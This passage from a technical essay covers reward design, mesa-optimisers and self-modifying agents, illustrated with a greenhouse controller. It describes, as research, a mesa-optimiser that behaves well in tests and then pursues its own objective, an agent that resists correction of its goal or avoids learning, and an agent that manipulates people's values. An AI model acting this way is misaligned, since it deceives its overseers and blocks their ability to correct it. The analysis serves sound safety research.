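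However, Singh and colleagues argue that this same property makes shaping useless against some lasting limitations. The bird that cannot see the worm gets stuck because it already follows the optimal policy for its faulty model. A shaping reward would leave that policy optimal, so the bird would stay stuck. To compensate for a permanent flaw like this, the designer has to change what the agent ultimately tries to do, and then has no guarantee that the agent will behave well if someone later repairs the flaw.

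### Finding the flaw

Sorg writes that the key is to identify the limitations in the agent's architecture and design the reward to compensate for them. In the bird experiments, Sorg and colleagues knew the limitations because they had built them in. They chose the terms of the internal reward by intuition and used the search only to set the weights. The search also required simulating the flawed agent in its environment for thousands of steps. A designer with an unfamiliar machine may not have a simulator that reproduces its flaws.

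An agent can look for a better reward while it runs. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that gradually adjusts the internal reward using the agent's own experience. This takes computing time that the agent could otherwise spend on planning. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes two claims. *Weak mitigation* means that the agent does better with some internal reward than with the designer's objective, however much computing it takes to find that reward. *Strong mitigation* means that an agent with a fixed computing budget does better if it uses part of the budget to look for such a reward.

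To test the second claim, they split the agent into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which sets the actor's internal reward and learns from the objective reward. In a 5 by 3 foraging grid, this arrangement did better than planning with the objective reward when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds for each decision. With more time, planning further ahead with the objective reward did better, and a conventional agent that planned 11 steps ahead acted optimally.

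The arrangement also worked in the board game Othello, which has about $10^{28}$ states on a standard board. With the most demanding planning settings, the critic nearly doubled the computing time for each move. But given equal computing time, the agent with a critic still did better, because its actor could choose good moves with less planning.

The critic only partly answers the objection. The designer still chooses the set of rewards the critic can select from, and the critic can have its own limitations. In a simulated taxi task, one critic did well when the actor had a correct model of the world, but badly when the actor had to learn the model. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the changes in the actor may have misled the critic. A critic also needs feedback about the objective. In the greenhouse, it would need the true air temperature, and if a reliable thermometer could provide that,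 the controller could use the thermometer directly. A critic would be more useful if the feedback came rarely, for example from a weekly check by the grower.

In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues, who include Barto, consider this good advice for designers who write rewards by hand, since agents often learn to collect the rewards for intermediate steps without reaching the goal. But they argue that rewards that include some of the "how" can still work very well if an extensive search finds them.

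Sorg notes that a reward can even specify the "how" completely. The designer can produce any deterministic policy $\pi$ by giving a reward of 0 for the action that $\pi$ prescribes and −1 for every other action. An agent that looks one step ahead will then follow $\pi$, however poor its model of the world. (This is close to one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, in which the reward is for doing what the policy does.) Such a reward makes planning errors harmless, but the designer has to know the right action in advance, and the agent cannot adapt if the environment changes. A reward for reaching a goal leaves more to the agent, so the agent can adapt better, but its limitations matter more.

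Random hardware faults are harder to offset than the limitations in these experiments. A designer can compensate for a thermometer that always reads 3 °C too high by changing the target. But suppose a fault flips the target stored in the register from 20 to 4 in 1 chip in 100, and the designer cannot tell which chip it will be. If the designer stored 4 in every chip, the same flip would change the faulty chip's target to 20, but the other 99 chips would keep their greenhouses at 4 °C.

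## How faults arise in search and spread through self-modification

The faults considered so far begin in the hardware, after somebody has written the right program. A fault can also begin in the program itself, especially if a computer search produced it. Engineers often specify only a score and have a computer search through many candidate programs for the one that scores best. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of machine translation, where it is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the system directly.

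Demski and Garrabrant argue that such a program can have a goal of its own. If the problem is hard and the range of candidates is rich enough, some of the best candidates may themselves work by searching, comparing possible plans and picking the one that ranks highest on some objective. The original search is the *base optimiser*, and a program that searches in this way is a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The mesa-optimiser's objective has to produce good results in the cases that the base optimiser checks, or the program would have been rejected, but it need not be the same as the base optimiser's objective. Running the original search again would be pointless, so the mesa-optimiser has to simplify the problem somehow, and its objective will tend to be an easier substitute. For example, a search for a good pizza maker might find one whose objective is to knead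 dough.

Suppose the greenhouse engineer scores candidate controllers by how much of the crop survives in a set of simulated winters. The outside air is damp in all of them, so heating is the only way to get a low humidity reading. The search selects a controller that plans ahead to keep the humidity low and gets a perfect score. Then a real winter brings a dry frost. The humidity is already low, so the controller leaves the heater off and the plants freeze. The engineer's score ranked the outcomes correctly and the chip ran its program correctly, but the program had the wrong objective. A designer who gives a limited agent a different reward from her own chooses that reward, but nobody chose this controller's objective or knows what it is.

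Kosoy's $T$ models how realisations arise, so it could in principle include such a search. The dead plants would then count against the engineer's choice of score.

Demski and Garrabrant's main example is again evolution, which gave people goals other than reproduction. The example shows that a search can produce optimisers whose goals differ from what it selects for, but not how often an engineer's search would do so.

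Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that testing would reveal the problem. A mesa-optimiser that understood its situation might perform well in tests so that it would be kept, then pursue its own objective once they were over. They simplify the difficulty to finding a program that only ever prints 1, without being able to understand its code. Some programs of length $L$ print 1 for a long time and then print 0. Let $BB(L)$ be the longest any of them takes to print 0. To be sure of an arbitrary program of that length, one would have to watch it print 1 for that long, and $BB(L)$ grows faster than any computable function. Restricting the search to fast programs does not avoid this, because a slightly longer program can still take enormously longer to print 0. The argument concerns complete certainty from behaviour alone, and they accept that the problem would be easy for someone who could examine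 the code.

### When an agent keeps its goal

An agent's program can also change because the agent rewrites it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would choose to do this. In the paper's model, each action $a_t = (\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})$ consists of what the agent does in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. In another version, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its next policy is optimal for that function.

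They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its current one | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one it will have by then | Avoids harmful changes |

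A hedonistic greenhouse controller would give itself a utility function that is always 1 and could then let the plants freeze. An ignorant controller might overwrite its program by accident, because it expects to carry on as before whatever it does to itself. A realistic controller foresees that a changed program would let the plants freeze, and it counts this as a loss. It values an action $a = (\check a, \pi')$ after a history $h$ as

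$$Q(ha) = E_e\big[\,u(hae) + \gamma\, V^{\pi'}(hae)\,\big]$$

where $u$ is its current utility function, with values between 0 and 1, $e$ is the next percept, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. $V^{\pi'}$ is the value, still according to $u$, of letting the new policy take over.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, every later policy $\pi_t$ does equally well by the original utility function on the histories that actually occur:

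$$Q_1(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so installing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping $\pi_1$, and an optimal agent will not install it. Hibbard's 2012 proof showed only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that modify themselves when doing so doesn't change expected value. The agent can still replace its code with a faster version that behaves the same way.

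The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best action and knows how each modification will change its behaviour. The agent's beliefs and utility function must not depend on the modifications. The theorem also assumes that only the agent's own actions can change its program, so it does not cover a stray particle that flips a register.

Keeping the original goal can also cause problems. If the engineer typed 4 instead of 20, a realistic controller will resist her attempts to correct it. If she designed it to revise its utility function as it learns what growers want, it has a reason to stop itself from learning. It may also remove any built-in tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short term.

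### Four imperfections

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model but drop the assumptions of perfect choice and perfect knowledge. Utility is again at most 1 per step, so the most an agent can get from any step onwards is $1/(1-\gamma)$. They consider four imperfections and calculate how much of this value an agent can lose, looking ahead from step $t$:

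| Agent | Imperfection | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$-optimiser | Its choice at the start can be worse than the best one by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\min\big(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\; 1/(1-\gamma)\big)$ |
| $\varepsilon$-misaligned | Its utility function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ |
| $\varepsilon$-ignorant | Its probability for any set of next percepts is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ |
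| Impatient | Its discount factor $\gamma$ is lower than the correct one, $\gamma^*$ | About $(2(\gamma^*)^k - 1)/(1-\gamma^*)$, where $\gamma^k = 1/2$ |

Only the first limit depends on the time $t$, but the others can still be large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the most an agent can get is 10. An error of 0.01 can reduce what it gets by 0.2 if the error is in the utility function, and by about 1.65 if it is in the probabilities. Prediction errors accumulate within each forecast, because the chance that the predicted and true histories have diverged after $n$ steps can be as high as $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

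Impatience can lose even more utility. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives the first six or seven steps as much weight as all later steps together. It might therefore choose full utility for those steps and none afterwards over no utility for those steps and full utility afterwards. If the correct discount factor is 0.95, this choice loses about 8.5 out of a possible 20.

These three losses stay the same through any number of self-modifications because the agent still optimises perfectly. It installs only successors that are optimal according to its mistaken knowledge, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to what the agent believes and wants. Each successor inherits the error but has no reason to add to it.

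An $\varepsilon$-optimiser has no such protection. If a successor will lose $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards, discounting reduces that loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The first agent can therefore accept the successor whenever $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \varepsilon$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$.

### Forty-four good nights

Tětek and colleagues show that the loss can come close to this limit by constructing a chain of policies, each of which installs the next. In a greenhouse version with invented numbers, a new controller takes over every night. The utility is 1 for a warm night and 0 for a cold one, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, or 1% of the maximum discounted total. Controllers 1 to 44 heat the greenhouse and then install the next controller. Controller 45 and all its successors leave the heater off.

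| Night | Loss from this night onwards, out of 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.29 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.56 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 |

Measured from the first night, endless cold nights from night 45 onwards reduce discounted utility by only $10 \times 0.9^{44} \approx 0.097$, which is within the permitted error and a very small loss to someone who cares only about that measure. But designers may discount because planning for the distant future takes too much computing, and still care about night 45. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With the same relative error of 1%, the limit reaches the maximum by step 8 if $\gamma$ is 0.5, and by step 460 if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

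A single fixed program that heated for 44 nights and then stopped would have the same score on the first night. The comparison with agents that cannot modify themselves therefore depends on what we require of them. If such an agent must choose an action within 0.1 of the best every night, it will still turn the heater on for night 45. Self-modification matters because an early controller can install a successor that does not meet this standard.

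The limit on an $\varepsilon$-optimiser's loss also applies only to the average over possible histories. The first controller could install a program that never heats again after some rare sensor reading. If the reading has a probability of 1%, the expected loss is at most 0.1, even though every plant dies after that reading.

Tětek and colleagues analyse the worst case, assuming that the agent can make any modification at any time. They do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this, and they suggest that an agent whose errors are random and usually small might behave quite differently. For errors of knowledge, however, they show that randomness helps little. In one of their examples, the expected loss is still a quarter of the worst case if the errors in the utility function are independently $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.

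### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

Limited computing power also makes it hard for an agent to judge changes to itself. To work out what it would do on a faster computer, it would have to simulate that computer on its present one, which would be too slow to keep up with events in the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes that the agent instead learn from experience how its actions affect the utility it later obtains.

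Leaving out some refinements, the agent first looks back from the present step $t$ and calculates the value that followed each earlier action $a_i$:

$$v_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Here $h_j$ is the history up to step $j$. The denominator corrects for recent actions having had less time to produce utility. The agent then looks for a program that explains these values, preferring short programs, and uses it to predict the value of each possible next action. This program is the agent's model of itself. If extra memory was followed by better results in the past, the model will predict better results from more memory. Before the agent acts freely, its designers impose upgrades, damage and protective measures on it so that it has examples to learn from. A greenhouse controller could learn this way that a second and third register are worth having.

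Hibbard states a *design intention* for this agent. It should be able to judge increases in its own computing resources, prevent other agents from predicting it by sometimes acting at random, and pursue human values as they develop without manipulating them. His earlier proof that an agent will not modify itself does not apply here, because the new agent violates the proof's assumptions in four ways, each of which might make it depart from the intention:

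| Departure from the proof's assumptions | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| Limited resources prevent it from exactly maximising expected utility | Estimate the errors, and start the agent only when they are below a threshold |
| It judges actions by a learned model, not by calculating its future policy | Learning programs such as DeepMind's Atari player suggest that such models can be accurate |
| The environment can alter it by means other than observations | Devote substantial resources to defending it |
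| It sometimes acts at random | It does so only when it calculates that a random action has the highest value |

The results of Tětek and colleagues make the first answer look weak, because a small error at the start does not rule out a large loss later. The threshold that the agent has to meet before it starts is like the $\varepsilon$ of the first greenhouse controller. The third departure includes the stray particle, and Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that any real-world agent could be safe from such interference.

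Hibbard would also exclude any action that directly rewrites the agent's program. The agent could still use new hardware, or a more efficient version of part of the program, after checking that it performs the intended calculation. Where a proof is impractical, the agent could test the replacement on sample inputs until the chance of an error was low enough. Hibbard makes these checks available to the agent's self-model but does not force the agent to use them, because a compulsory check that conflicted with its utility function would give it a motive to remove the check. He concedes that a proposal this complex is likely to contain mistakes, and he recommends estimating and reducing the probability of failure instead of expecting a proof of safety.

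### Penalising drift without blocking repairs

Everitt and colleagues assume that the utility function takes no account of self-modification, so it can penalise a change of program only through the results. A designer could include the agent's successive programs in the function's input and subtract a fixed amount $c$ for every change. Everitt and colleagues see no need for this in a perfect agent and warn that it would discourage useful changes. Writing a function that permits only useful changes might be difficult.

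In the greenhouse programs, using three registers instead of one raises the score only from 0.99 to about 0.9997. A three-register controller that tolerates errors of up to 0.01 might therefore discard its two extra registers, lowering its score by about 0.0097. A penalty of more than about 0.0003 would prevent this, but a penalty of more than about 0.0097 would also stop a one-register controller from adding registers. The designer can choose a suitable penalty here only because she knows how much the extra registers raise the score.

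A fixed penalty for changes also applies to repairs. If a particle flips the target from 20 to 4, changing it back incurs the penalty $c$. The designer could instead penalise any difference from the intended design, but the utility function would then need a record of that design that the fault cannot alter. The ideal world in Kosoy's two-world metric provides such a record. Even with this record, a penalty for differences in the program's text would discourage extra registers and faster code.

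A better penalty would depend on how much value the change loses, as measured by the original utility function. The penalty could be the largest expected loss at any future step, without discounting. In the chain of controllers, the first controller's score would then fall by 10 for the cold nights ahead, in addition to the 0.097 it already loses. If that controller had to score within 0.1 of the best possible under this rule, it could not install the chain. Restoring the target and adding registers would incur no penalty, because neither makes the results worse.

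This rule is hard to follow because, to measure a loss, the agent must know how well the best policy would do, which is exactly what an imperfect optimiser gets wrong. The agent must also look indefinitely far ahead, although the designer may have introduced discounting because the agent could not do so. Tětek and colleagues note that knowing the size of its own errors might not help an agent, since its reasoning about them is subject to the same errors. Using a search to find a controller does not easily avoid these problems, because a controller that scores well on the penalty in tests may still have a different objective.

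The rule would also block repairs to the goal itself. If the engineer made a typing error in the original utility function, the agent would count correcting it as a loss. To allow the correction, the utility function would have to refer to what people want now, not only what the engineer first wrote, but this would give the agent a reason to change what people want.

Hibbard tries to remove that incentive by comparing how people would judge the same events before and after an action. Let $v_{\text{before}}$ be the value of those events according to people's values just before the action, and $v_{\text{after}}$ the value according to their values at some later time. In the strictest version of his test, the action gets no credit if

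$$v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{before}} > 0$$

at any later time. The milder versions look at the average difference or at whether it tends to rise. If a controller persuades the grower to like a cold greenhouse, her rating of the same winter might rise from 0.3 to 0.9, and the controller gets nothing for it. But it would also get nothing for correctly teaching her that her tomatoes do well at 18 °C, if she then gave a higher rating to a winter at that temperature.
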